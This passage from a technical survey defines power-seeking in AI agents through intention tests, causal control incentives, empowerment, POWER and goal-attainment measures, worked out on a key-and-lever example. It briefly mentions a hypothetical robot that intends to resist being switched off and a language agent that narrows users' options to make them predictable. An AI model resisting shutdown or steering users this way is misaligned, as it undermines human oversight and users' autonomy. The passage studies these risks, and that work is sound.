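Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain an action. Ward and colleagues describe a woman, also called Alice, who gives to charity in order to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. They therefore apply the test to sets of outcomes. For the policy π that the agent follows and some alternative policy π′, the condition is

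E(U | π) ≤ E(U[S(π)] | π′)

where S is a set of variables and S(π) gives the values they take under π. The agent intends the outcomes in S if no smaller set would satisfy the condition. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but which plays no part in her reasons. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is guaranteed, so that an agent gets no credit for results that would have happened by luck.

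In the key example, the test separates three agents that all have an instrumental control incentive on the key:

- The agent that wants X and pays 0.1 intends to hold the key. If it were guaranteed the key, not fetching it would yield 1, which is better than 0.9.
- The agent that wants O intends to be without the key and also intends to save the 0.1. Neither reason is enough alone. If fetching were free, it would still lead to X, and if fetching somehow left the agent without the key, it would still cost 0.1.
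- The agent that wants X but would have to pay 1.5 intends only to save the cost. Being without the key is a side effect.

Only the first agent seeks the key, so intention is closer than the incentive to what people mean by power-seeking. Intention covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues' coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps that was certain to happen anyway.

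Another difference appears when the agent has backups. Suppose the agent fetches a ring with two keys, either of which opens the door. If it lost one, it could use the other and its utility would stay the same, so there is no control incentive on either key alone. Carey's version of the incentive applies to sets of variables, so it is present on the two keys together. Under Ward and colleagues' test, the agent intends to hold each key, because it would not need to make the trip if it were guaranteed either one. Checking variables one at a time for control incentives could therefore miss an agent that has backups.

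Despite these differences, the graph criterion for intention is the same. The outcome must lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility. But the test uses the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him in that way.

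Researchers usually can't inspect an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of one agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so collecting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course.

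The behavioural test can mislead if guaranteeing the outcome also gives the system another reason to behave differently. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

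### A second decision

These definitions all assume that the agent makes a single decision, which is a serious limitation for a theory of power-seeking. A means of control is valuable because of what the agent can do with it later, so a model of acquiring one must include a later decision.

In the key example, let the agent first decide whether to fetch the key and then, knowing whether it has the key, choose lever X, Y or Z. The outcome has this structural function:

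F = the ending for the chosen lever if the agent holds the key, and O otherwise

The graph is the same whether or not the agent holds the key, because an arrow from the lever choice to the outcome means only that the choice can matter in some circumstances. The function shows what the key adds.

Fetching the key also changes the agent's incentives, which depend on what it observes. An agent that wants X and sees that it has the key gets 0.9 by choosing lever X. If the outcome responded instead to lever Y, the agent would get −0.1, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the outcome. An agent that sees it has no key lacks this incentive, because its choice of lever wouldn't change anything. Fetching the key therefore moves the agent from a situation in which its next decision can't affect the outcome to one in which it can, which is a reasonable formal description of gaining a lever.

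The agent's incentive to control the key now depends on what it will do later. If it wants X but would always pull lever Y, it has no incentive to control the key, because the key is useless to it. Carey gives a similar example of a combination lock that opens only on 9 and 9. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second digit is.

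Carey therefore distinguishes four claims about an incentive at one decision. The incentive may be present whatever policy the agent follows at its other decisions, under every policy that is optimal overall, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. Each claim implies the next. An agent that wants X pulls lever X under every optimal policy, so the incentive on the key is present under all optimal policies, but not under every policy.

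The graph criterion still helps to rule out incentives. Carey shows that if the modeller treats all other decisions as chance events and finds no path from the remaining decision through the variable to the utility, none of the four claims can be true.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two shortcuts for avoiding multiple decisions. One is to treat the agent's whole plan, such as "fetch the key, then pull lever X", as a single decision. This works for one agent, but the model no longer shows which step an incentive belongs to. The other is to hold every decision but one fixed, which ignores how agents adapt their other decisions. For example, if we assume the agent will keep pulling lever Y, we will conclude that the key is worthless to it, even though it would switch to lever X once it had the key.

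### Agents that adapt to each other

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) extends causal models to situations with several decisions and several agents, each with its own utility. These models, called causal games, can be used to work out what an intervention would do given that the agents choose their policies strategically. For example, they can be used to check whether setting a variable to a particular value would raise an agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

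Hammond and colleagues also add variables for the agents' decision rules and for the probabilities that govern the rest of the game. Arrows between these variables show which decision rules depend on which other features of the game. The model can then represent an agent that changes its policy because it knows about an intervention.

In the key example, suppose someone welds lever X in place. If the agent that wants X finds out before it sets off, it doesn't fetch the key and gets 0. If it finds out only after fetching the key, it gets −0.1, the penalty for fetching it. A basic causal influence diagram can't represent this difference. A causal game can, using an arrow from the workings of the lever to the agent's rule for deciding whether to fetch the key.

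Causal games don't yet have a full theory of control incentives. Carey, a co-author of Hammond's, says that a complete analysis for several agents remains to be done and could change the results in either direction. Assuming that a rival acts rationally limits what the rival might do, which could rule out some incentives. But if the rival can observe an agent's policy and respond to it, the policy can have effects along paths that aren't in the original graph. For example, a guard who knows that the agent tends to go after keys might change the lock.

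Whether a model shows a control incentive also depends on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey discusses an example from Paul Christiano about a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole program as an agent whose objective is reward, it can have an incentive to control the next state of its environment. If the modeller treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, it has no such incentive, because the estimate depends on the current state and the action but not on the next state. The program behaves the same way in both models. Finding no control incentive in a diagram is therefore weak reassurance unless there are good grounds for drawing the diagram that way.

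According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, the criterion for a single decision is safe to use if nothing else in the system adapts to the intervention. The Q-learner does not meet this condition, because its estimates come from experience and would change if its actions began to have different effects.

### Knowing the graph and the strength of an incentive

The criteria are reliable only if the causal graph is accurate. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers often know the relevant causal relationships because they chose the system's objective and much of its setup. This is plausible for a recommender's reward, but less so for a system that acts in the wider world, where a missing arrow may be a route to control that nobody thought of.

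One hope is that a capable system could supply the graph itself. Carey cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt implying that if an agent can achieve its goals under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned that environment's causal structure. He doubts this will help much in practice, because real systems can't cope with every possible change, and whatever they know about causes may be spread over millions of numerical weights that are hard to interpret.

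Causal diagrams are also poor at representing relationships that change over time, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The two-decision model of the key avoids this problem because the modeller knew in advance that there was a key and what it would open. A graph for an agent that might invent a new tool or persuade a stranger to help would have to include every such possibility from the start. Carey suggests that a tree of choices and chance events may sometimes be a better model, because each branch can have different variables and causal relationships.

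Finally, the graph criteria do not measure the strength of an incentive, so one worth a thousandth of a unit of utility looks the same as one worth a million units. If the structural functions are known, a natural measure is the difference between the two sides of the incentive formula, which is 0.9 − (−0.1) = 1 for the agent that wants X. This difference is often difficult to measure with real data. Someone could confiscate the key after the agent had fetched it, but nobody can show a person one set of posts and also observe the opinions she would have had after seeing another. Carey notes that no experiment can measure such combinations directly without extra assumptions.

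Even a precise measure of strength would apply to one goal at a time. Carey presents the instrumental control incentive as a way to formalise the idea of an instrumental goal, but counting the goals that create this incentive on the key doesn't show how many favour taking it. In the two-decision version with a fetching cost of 0.1, agents that want only X, only Y, only Z or only O all have the incentive, but the one that wants O stays away from the key. To find out whether most goals favour taking it, one has to compare what agents with different goals could achieve with and without the key, or leave goals out and measure how much the agent can change through its actions, as empowerment does.

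## Empowerment: control measured without goals

Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into future states. It does not depend on what the agent wants. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) motivates the measure with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it lets them do more.

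### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a variable S measures how uncertain someone is about its value before seeing it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with three equally likely values has log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If the value is certain, the entropy is 0.

Mutual information measures how much one variable tells us about another. For an action A and a later state S, it is

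I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once we know the action. Suppose the agent in the key example is already in the room and pulls each lever a third of the time. Before we know which lever it pulled, our uncertainty about the ending is 1.585 bits. Afterwards it is 0, so the mutual information is 1.585 bits. If the agent pulls lever X half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, it is 1.5 bits. If the agent always pulls lever X, it is 0, because we knew the ending all along.

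Mutual information therefore depends on the agent's habits as well as on what the levers do. Channel capacity depends only on the levers, because it is the largest mutual information that any distribution of actions could produce:

C = max I(A; S), over all distributions p(a)

The idea comes from communication engineering, where A is the signal someone sends down a line, S is the signal that arrives, and C is the most information the line can reliably carry.

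### Empowerment in the key example

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to its sensor readings after the last action. They wanted a general substitute for specific measures of success, such as the sugar around a bacterium or a person's bank balance. They drew partly on the board game Othello, in which players do better on average when they have more moves available.

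In the key example, an agent that has gone off has 0 bits of empowerment, because nothing it does changes the ending. An agent in the room has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. At the start, an agent looking two steps ahead has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because it can still reach all four endings. Either move reduces its empowerment, but taking the key reduces it much less.

Salge and colleagues show that when each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates this result for a fixed number of steps. So in predictable worlds, ranking situations by empowerment gives the same order as ranking them by the number of reachable states.

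The two measures differ when actions can fail. Suppose each lever leads to its own ending 80 per cent of the time and to each of the other two endings 10 per cent of the time. The levers are equally reliable, so the agent gets the most information through by pulling them equally often. The calculation then has three steps:

1. All three endings are equally likely, so H(S) = log₂ 3 = 1.585.
2. Once we know the lever, the remaining uncertainty is H(S | A) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.258 + 0.664 = 0.922.
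3. Empowerment is 1.585 − 0.922 = 0.663 bits.

A 20 per cent failure rate thus removes more than half of the agent's empowerment. The loss is smaller if a failed lever jams all the levers, because nobody can mistake a jam for one of the three endings. Empowerment is then 0.8 × 1.585 = 1.268 bits.

| Situation | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| After going off | 0 |
| In the room, levers always work | 1.585 |
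| In the room, 20 per cent of pulls jam the levers | 1.268 |
| In the room, 20 per cent of pulls lead to a wrong ending | 0.663 |
| In the room, every lever picks an ending at random | 0 |

Unlike a reachable set, empowerment reflects the loss of control in the last row, and it does so without a probability threshold.

If the levers differ, pulling them equally often may not be best. Suppose lever X always produces one result, lever Y always produces another, and lever Z produces either with equal probability. Pulling all three equally often carries two-thirds of a bit, whereas pulling only X and Y equally often carries a full bit. In general, researchers find the best distribution with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities, raises the probability of actions whose results differ most from the average, and repeats until the probabilities settle.

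### Why capacity measures causal influence

Mutual information alone can't show who influences what. Suppose the levers do nothing. A hidden timer chooses the ending and lights a lamp above the matching lever, and the agent always pulls the lever under the lit lamp. The lever pulled and the ending then share 1.585 bits of information, even though the agent has no influence on the ending.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare measuring information flow to tracking water in a river. The usual method is to add a dye that doesn't occur naturally in the river, so any dye found downstream must have come from where it was added. Similarly, their causal information flow is the mutual information between two variables when someone intervenes on the first.

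In one example, two variables X and Y both copy the same coin toss. They share 1 bit of information, but the causal flow from X to Y is 0 because setting X does not change Y. Influence can also exist without correlation. A fourth variable, Z, is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match. Since they always match, Z is always 0 and correlates with nothing. But if someone holds Y fixed, the coin determines Z through X, which is a causal flow of 1 bit.

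Capacity involves the same kind of intervention. To find the maximum, we must let the actions follow any distribution, regardless of what the agent would normally do or what else is going on. Klyubin and colleagues say that capacity is causal because it requires complete control over the input, while mutual information is symmetric. No way of choosing among the dummy levers affects the ending, so empowerment is 0.

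This only works if the probabilities of the results are causal. Estimating them from records of the agent following the lamp would wrongly give 1.585 bits. Salge and colleagues therefore allow estimates from recorded behaviour only when we can rule out both a common cause of the action and the result, and any influence of the result on the action.

Unlike empowerment, causal information flow also depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent in the room that always pulls lever X produces a flow of 0 bits but has 1.585 bits of empowerment, because it could have pulled another lever. If it had only one possible action, its empowerment would be 0 as well. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) confirms this in a small model whose state changes although the agent has only one action. Empowerment there is 0 over one, two and three steps, so a system can keep changing without controlling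 anything.

### Plans that respond to what happens

The original definition, called open-loop empowerment, assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In the closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what the agent has observed.

For example, suppose the room has three equally likely wirings, and each lever leads to a different ending in each one. A sign inside the room shows the wiring. An agent that must choose its lever before it sets off can only choose between O and a random one of X, Y and Z, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If it can read the sign before choosing a lever, it can bring about any of the four endings, which is 2 bits.

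Ordinary mutual information is a poor guide to influence in such cases, because it also includes the effect of the sign on the agent's choice. Researchers therefore use directed information, which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far tell us about each new observation, given the earlier ones:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

In the example, the maximum occurs when the agent takes the key three-quarters of the time and then chooses evenly among the endings. The first step contributes 0.811 bits and the second 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.189 bits, for a total of 2 bits.

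*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that closed-loop empowerment over everything that happens is always at least as large as open-loop empowerment. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings, but it could matter a lot for an agent that gathers information before it acts.

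Empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. With one step, only walls right next to the agent affect empowerment, so a small cell can score as highly as an open field. With five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable squares, to 5.52 bits, or about 46. It also tends to be higher in squares that are closer on average to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covers only five steps.

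### What the world allows and what the agent believes

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) distinguish several kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, so it measures the control the environment allows. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. True empowerment would be what the agent can actually do, given its possible mistakes and the limits its goals place on its choices.

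Comparing objective and subjective empowerment helps with a problem that reachable sets leave unsolved, which is that an agent may not know which action leads to which outcome. If the levers always work but have no labels, the agent's objective empowerment is 1.585 bits. If it thinks each lever is equally likely to lead to any ending, its subjective empowerment is 0. Labelling the levers raises its subjective empowerment to 1.585 bits and doesn't change its objective empowerment.

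Wilson and colleagues show how an agent can gain subjective empowerment by exploring. Their agent starts in a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. It can go left, right or to a cue that shows which arm has the cheese. If it goes left or right, it can't leave that arm.

At the start, left and right look the same to the agent, because each offers an even chance of cheese or shock. It has only two distinguishable options, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it goes left or right, its empowerment falls to 0. If it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to 1.585 bits. The cue doesn't change the maze, so someone who already knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.585 bits from the start.

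Wilson and colleagues say they have no working definition of true empowerment. Accurate probabilities matter, but an agent can have a high empowerment score without them. If someone swaps the labels on levers X and Y, the agent's objective and subjective empowerment both stay at 1.585 bits, but it will get Y whenever it tries for X.

It is also unclear how far an agent's goals should reduce its score. Wilson and colleagues give the example, which they credit to Polani, of a footballer in front of an open goal. The player could kick the ball anywhere but will certainly shoot, so they assign the player high potential empowerment and low actual empowerment. Potential empowerment is more useful for studying power-seeking, because a ruler who always gives the same order still has power despite having an actual empowerment of 0.

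### Plasticity

An agent's observations also influence its actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) calls this influence plasticity and measures it with the directed information from observations to actions. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity.

An agent and its environment can be treated as two systems that exchange signals, in which case the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment and vice versa. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. More chips give Bob more possible bets, and so more ways to influence what Alice does.

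Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time can't add up to more than a limit set by the length of the stretch and the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light comes on at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. In the rightmost room, the mouse fully controls the light and learns nothing new from it. The rooms in between allow some control and some learning.

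The theorem concerns the influence of one particular agent's behaviour, rather than the most influence any behaviour could have, so it doesn't imply that agents must stop learning to gain power. In the room with three possible wirings, an agent that always wants Y reads the sign and pulls the right lever, so the sign completely determines its action. Its plasticity is 1.585 bits and the directed information from its actions is 0, yet it gets Y every time. Its control over the outcome comes from responding to what it observes. The limit also applies only within a single period, so an agent can learn first and exert influence later.

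### Prediction and control

An agent that understands its environment can usually control it better, but training an agent to predict well does not necessarily increase its empowerment. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves that an agent can know every hidden fact about its environment and have no empowerment, like someone watching through a window. It also proves that an agent can have many bits of empowerment while knowing none of the hidden facts, like a robot that controls a light switch but does not know whether a door is latched.

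There are also two ways to predict perfectly. An agent can find out the hidden facts that decide the outcome, or it can force an outcome and then predict it, which Csaky calls overwriting. In the key example, an agent that has to predict the ending could study how someone else chooses levers, or it could get to the levers first and pull X. Csaky's example is a language agent that forces a user into a narrow set of options, which makes the user's later answers predictable even if the agent never works out what the user wants. So rewarding an agent only for accurate predictions could give it a reason to take control.

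Csaky also works out when an agent that maximises one of these quantities will do well on another. Each option gets two scores between 0 and 1, such as one for prediction and one for empowerment. The result depends on how much the gap between the scores varies across options. If the prediction score is always 0.1 higher, the same option is best for both. If the gap varies by 0.3, the best option for prediction can score up to 0.3 below the best option for empowerment on the empowerment scale. Close scores for the chosen option alone don't show that it is near the best for empowerment.

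### How children and adults choose interventions

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, tested whether people look for the kind of control that empowerment measures. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned a star into a star of another size, each with a small, a medium and a large slot. One always produced the same size, one matched the size to the slot, and one produced sizes at random. Participants saw 27 results before they had to make things themselves.

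The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. Forty-six per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults correctly chose the new slot on the matching machine, against a chance level of 33 per cent. Only 20 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults used the random machine. When participants had to make hats of different sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56 per cent of the time and adults 87 per cent.

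These tasks show that people can recognise control and use it, but not that they want it for its own sake, because participants needed the matching machine to do what the researchers had asked. A better test is which machine they chose to keep:

| Machine kept | Children, for work | Adults, for work | Children, for play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the slot | 49% | 75% | 31% |
| Always the same size | 31% | 18% | About a third |
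| Random | 20% | 7% | About a third |

For play, 59 per cent of adults still chose the matching machine, but children split almost evenly. So at least for children, the preference for control seems to depend on having something to make. But in studies that Yiu and colleagues cite, babies who could move a mobile by kicking or turning their heads kept doing so after they had mostly stopped looking at it, which suggests the opposite.

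Empowerment also can't explain all of the choices. The choice of slot carries 1.585 bits on the matching machine and 0 bits on the other two. Yet for work, more adults kept the machine that always made the same size than kept the random one, perhaps because they valued reliability in itself.

In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried two machines. On one, the slot they chose determined a star's size, while its brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot determined brightness and size varied at random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46 per cent of children and 63 per cent of adults chose the right slot on the right machine, against a chance level of 12.5 per cent. For an extra-bright star, the figures were 42 and 70 per cent. Both machines have the same empowerment if we count every feature of the star, so participants must have considered which feature they needed to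 control.

### Irrelevant detail, horizons and computation

The most serious fault of empowerment as a measure of power, which it shares with a count of states, is that it gives trivial differences as much weight as important ones. A dial that sets a lamp to any of 1,000 barely different shades gives an agent almost 10 bits of empowerment, over six times as much as the choice among X, Y and Z. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an AI assistant designed to maximise a person's empowerment can make this mistake to an unlimited degree. It can give the person control over irrelevant details when it could have let them achieve any goal they might have. Empowerment does, however, set an upper limit in an inequality that involves goal attainment.

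Maximising empowerment also gives an agent no reason to use its power. In the key example, such an agent would take the key however good O was. If it could wait in the room, it would never pull a lever, because every ending has 0 bits of empowerment.

One remedy is to restrict the agent's sensors so that they register only the features that matter to it. The choice of sensor then determines which parts of the future state count, as Shah and colleagues note, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can push a box around a grid. Its empowerment is higher near the box if it can sense the box, but the same everywhere if it can't, even though its actions have the same effects on the world in both cases.

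Sensing too much also causes problems. Wilson and colleagues found that in a standard software version of the T-maze, the agent also observed its own position. Going left and going right therefore always looked different, and empowerment was at its maximum before the agent had learned anything. They suggest counting only observations that the agent has preferences about, which would fix the problem but make the measure depend on goals.

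The choice of horizon can also hide differences. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent in the maze can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every square has the same empowerment of 6.64 bits. If the horizon is too short, the agent misses anything just beyond it. For continuous quantities, such as position, the modeller must also decide how finely to distinguish outcomes, because the capacity can be infinite without noise or a limit on precision. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore defines empowerment relative to a stated horizon, resolution and energy cost. Empowerment values in bits are comparable only if these choices are the same.

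Empowerment is hard to compute in large environments. With five actions, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps, almost 10 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Noise adds to the computation because each sequence then has a distribution of results. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the short sequences that add most to empowerment and builds longer ones from where they end. This makes longer horizons feasible, but it can discard a sequence whose benefits come later, such as picking up a key long before reaching the door it opens.

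## Power measured by the goals an agent could attain

An agent that can set a lamp to a thousand barely different shades has more empowerment than one that can choose among three different futures. One way to avoid this result is to work out how well the agent could do at each of many possible goals and combine the answers. Turner and colleagues do this by averaging the value an agent could get under many reward functions. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) combine the probabilities that a person would attain each goal on a list.

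### POWER: average value over many reward functions

An agent's optimal value in a state s, written V(s), is the largest discounted sum of rewards it can expect from s. That value depends on the reward function R. Turner and colleagues draw reward functions at random and average the optimal value over them. If the average is high, the agent could do well at a wide range of goals from that state.

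This average has two faults as a measure of control. It includes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect because it is already there. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that is off stays in O permanently, so its average value is 5 if γ = 0.9 and 50 if γ = 0.99, although it controls nothing.

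Turner and colleagues correct both faults in their measure, which they call POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. The weights on later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the scaling divides by this total. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent could get at each future step, on the same scale as the rewards.

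In the key example, once the agent is off, it gets R(O) at every later step, so V(O) − R(O) equals R(O) × γ/(1 − γ). The scaling reduces this to R(O). The average of R(O) is 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.

An agent in the room pulls the lever for whichever of X, Y and Z has the highest reward, and gets that reward at every later step. By the same calculation, POWER is the average of the highest of the three rewards. The probability that all three are below a number m is m³, so the highest averages 3/4. POWER is therefore 3/4 with the key and 1/2 without it, whatever the discount rate.

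An agent with n endings to choose from has a POWER of n/(n + 1). A second ending raises POWER from 0.5 to 0.667, a third raises it to 0.75, and a thousand endings give 0.999. Each extra ending adds less than the one before because the agent can use only one and probably has a good one already.

Before it moves, the agent can reach all four endings. Its POWER is 0.778 if γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.8 as γ approaches 1. Taking the key therefore slightly reduces a patient agent's power, because the agent can no longer reach O. If γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.71 at the start, so taking the key increases it. To an impatient agent, being one step closer to X, Y and Z is worth more than keeping O available.

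Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. By this definition, taking the key seeks more power at any discount rate than going off does, even when both moves reduce the agent's POWER.

POWER also reflects how long an agent can stay in a high-reward state. Both agents from the section on reachable states can move between a home state and a second state. The agent that can stay in either state has a POWER of 0.667. The agent that must return home after every visit has a POWER of 0.588 if γ = 0.9, because it can collect the second state's reward only every other step.

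Moves that a patient agent can easily undo have little effect on its power. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from each of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Large changes in a patient agent's power therefore come from moves that are slow or impossible to reverse.

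Turner and colleagues argue that POWER measures control over the future better than empowerment does. In one example, an agent's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps in the horizon is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. In another, they compare two environments in which an agent passes through one state on its way to a later one, but can choose the two states independently in only one of the environments. Empowerment is the same in both at every horizon because it depends only on the agent's final state. POWER is higher where the choices are independent because the agent can then collect the best reward at both stages. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might also handle these cases.

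### Individual power: the chance of attaining each goal

Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, starts from a list of goals, each defined as the set of states in which a person would count it as attained. For each goal, they calculate the person's capability, which is roughly the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it. The capability is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the world reaches a final state without it. Otherwise, it is γ times the average capability in the next state, so goals that take longer count for less.

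The individual power of a person in state s is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where C(s, g) is her capability for goal g, the sum runs over all the goals on the list, and ζ is a number greater than 1.

In the key example, let the goals be the four endings and ignore delay. After going off, only O is attainable, so individual power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In the room, the agent can be sure of getting X, Y or Z, so individual power is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. In general, it is log₂ k for a free choice among k certain goals. Now suppose each lever works only 80 per cent of the time, and let ζ = 2. Each of the three goals contributes 0.8² = 0.64, which gives

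I = log₂(3 × 0.64) = log₂ 1.92 = 0.94 bits

Heitzig and Potham reach this formula through axioms, or conditions that they think a measure of power should satisfy. The ones for combining capabilities are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to |
| Monotonicity | Power rises continuously with each capability |
| Independence | A goal with the same capability in two situations has no effect on which one ranks higher |
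| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with a capability of 0 changes nothing |
| Reliability | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power |
| Delay | Discounting all the capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which situation ranks higher |
| Additivity | The power from two unconnected situations adds up |

The first four axioms imply that the measure transforms each capability in the same way, adds up the results, and then transforms the total. The reliability axiom implies that the transformation of each capability curves upwards, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more than going from 0.3 to 0.4. The delay axiom narrows this transformation to raising each capability to a fixed exponent, because scaling every capability by a common factor then scales the whole sum and leaves the order unchanged.

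Requiring power to add up across separate situations leads to the logarithm. Two separate rooms, each with three reliable levers, together allow nine combinations of endings, and log₂ 9 is twice log₂ 3. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham called the choice of a logarithm somewhat arbitrary. The choice doesn't affect how the measure ranks situations, but it does affect statements such as "this person lost two bits of power".

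The axioms for the capability of a single goal are weaker. They require, among other things, that the capability is 0 only if the goal is unattainable, and that it depends only on the capabilities in the possible next states. Many formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

### What the exponent does

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. If ζ were 1, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes would have 1 bit of power, and so would a person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

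A larger ζ can reverse a ranking. With ζ = 2, the room with 80 per cent levers ranks above going off. With ζ = 5, the room's individual power is −0.02 bits, below the 0 bits for going off, because one certain ending counts for more than a choice among three fairly likely ones.

Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 from symmetry. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If the outcome is certain whatever she does, she has 0 bits. If she can't influence the outcome and chance picks one of k with equal probability, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. They describe this last case as one where nature has all the power, so they think it should be as far below 0 as a free choice is above it, which requires ζ = 2.

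This argument is open to question. In the room, an agent whose levers pick an ending at random has −1.585 bits, and an agent that has gone off has 0 bits, yet neither has any influence on what happens. They differ only in how predictable their future is. The reliability axiom can also conflict with common judgments about who is better off. If a new bus timetable raises a woman's probability of being able to get to work from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers that of getting to hospital from 0.4 to 0.3, her individual power goes up, although many people would say she is worse off.

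### From attaining goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. Suppose someone doesn't know which goal an agent has and watches what happens. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states, or how many bits the observer learns about the goal on average. They prove that

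floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by actions ≤ empowerment

The floor is a number they calculate from individual power, and it rises whenever individual power rises above 0. For N equally likely goals, it is

floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N

where I is individual power and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For negative values of I, the floor is 0.

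The proof of the lowest step uses an observer who always guesses that the agent wanted whatever it got. If the agent usually attains its goal, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this success rate into a minimum number of bits that the outcome must reveal about the goal. The next step holds because the goal can affect the world only through the agent's actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than the actions carry. The last step holds because empowerment is the maximum over every way of acting, and pursuing goals is one of those ways.

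Suppose an agent in the room is equally likely to want X, Y or Z, and its levers lead to a wrong ending 20 per cent of the time. For ζ = 2, its individual power is 0.94 bits, which gives a floor of 0.28 bits. Its empowerment, its goal revelation and the information carried by its actions are all 0.663 bits. Individual power can exceed empowerment, as it does here, because only the floor has to be lower than empowerment.

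The floor applies only if no outcome satisfies two goals and no goal is already met at the start. All the results also assume that everyone can observe the full state.

### Why none of the steps reverses

A high value at one point in the chain doesn't guarantee a high value at the point below it. Four agents in the room with reliable levers show this, if each is equally likely to want X, Y or Z:
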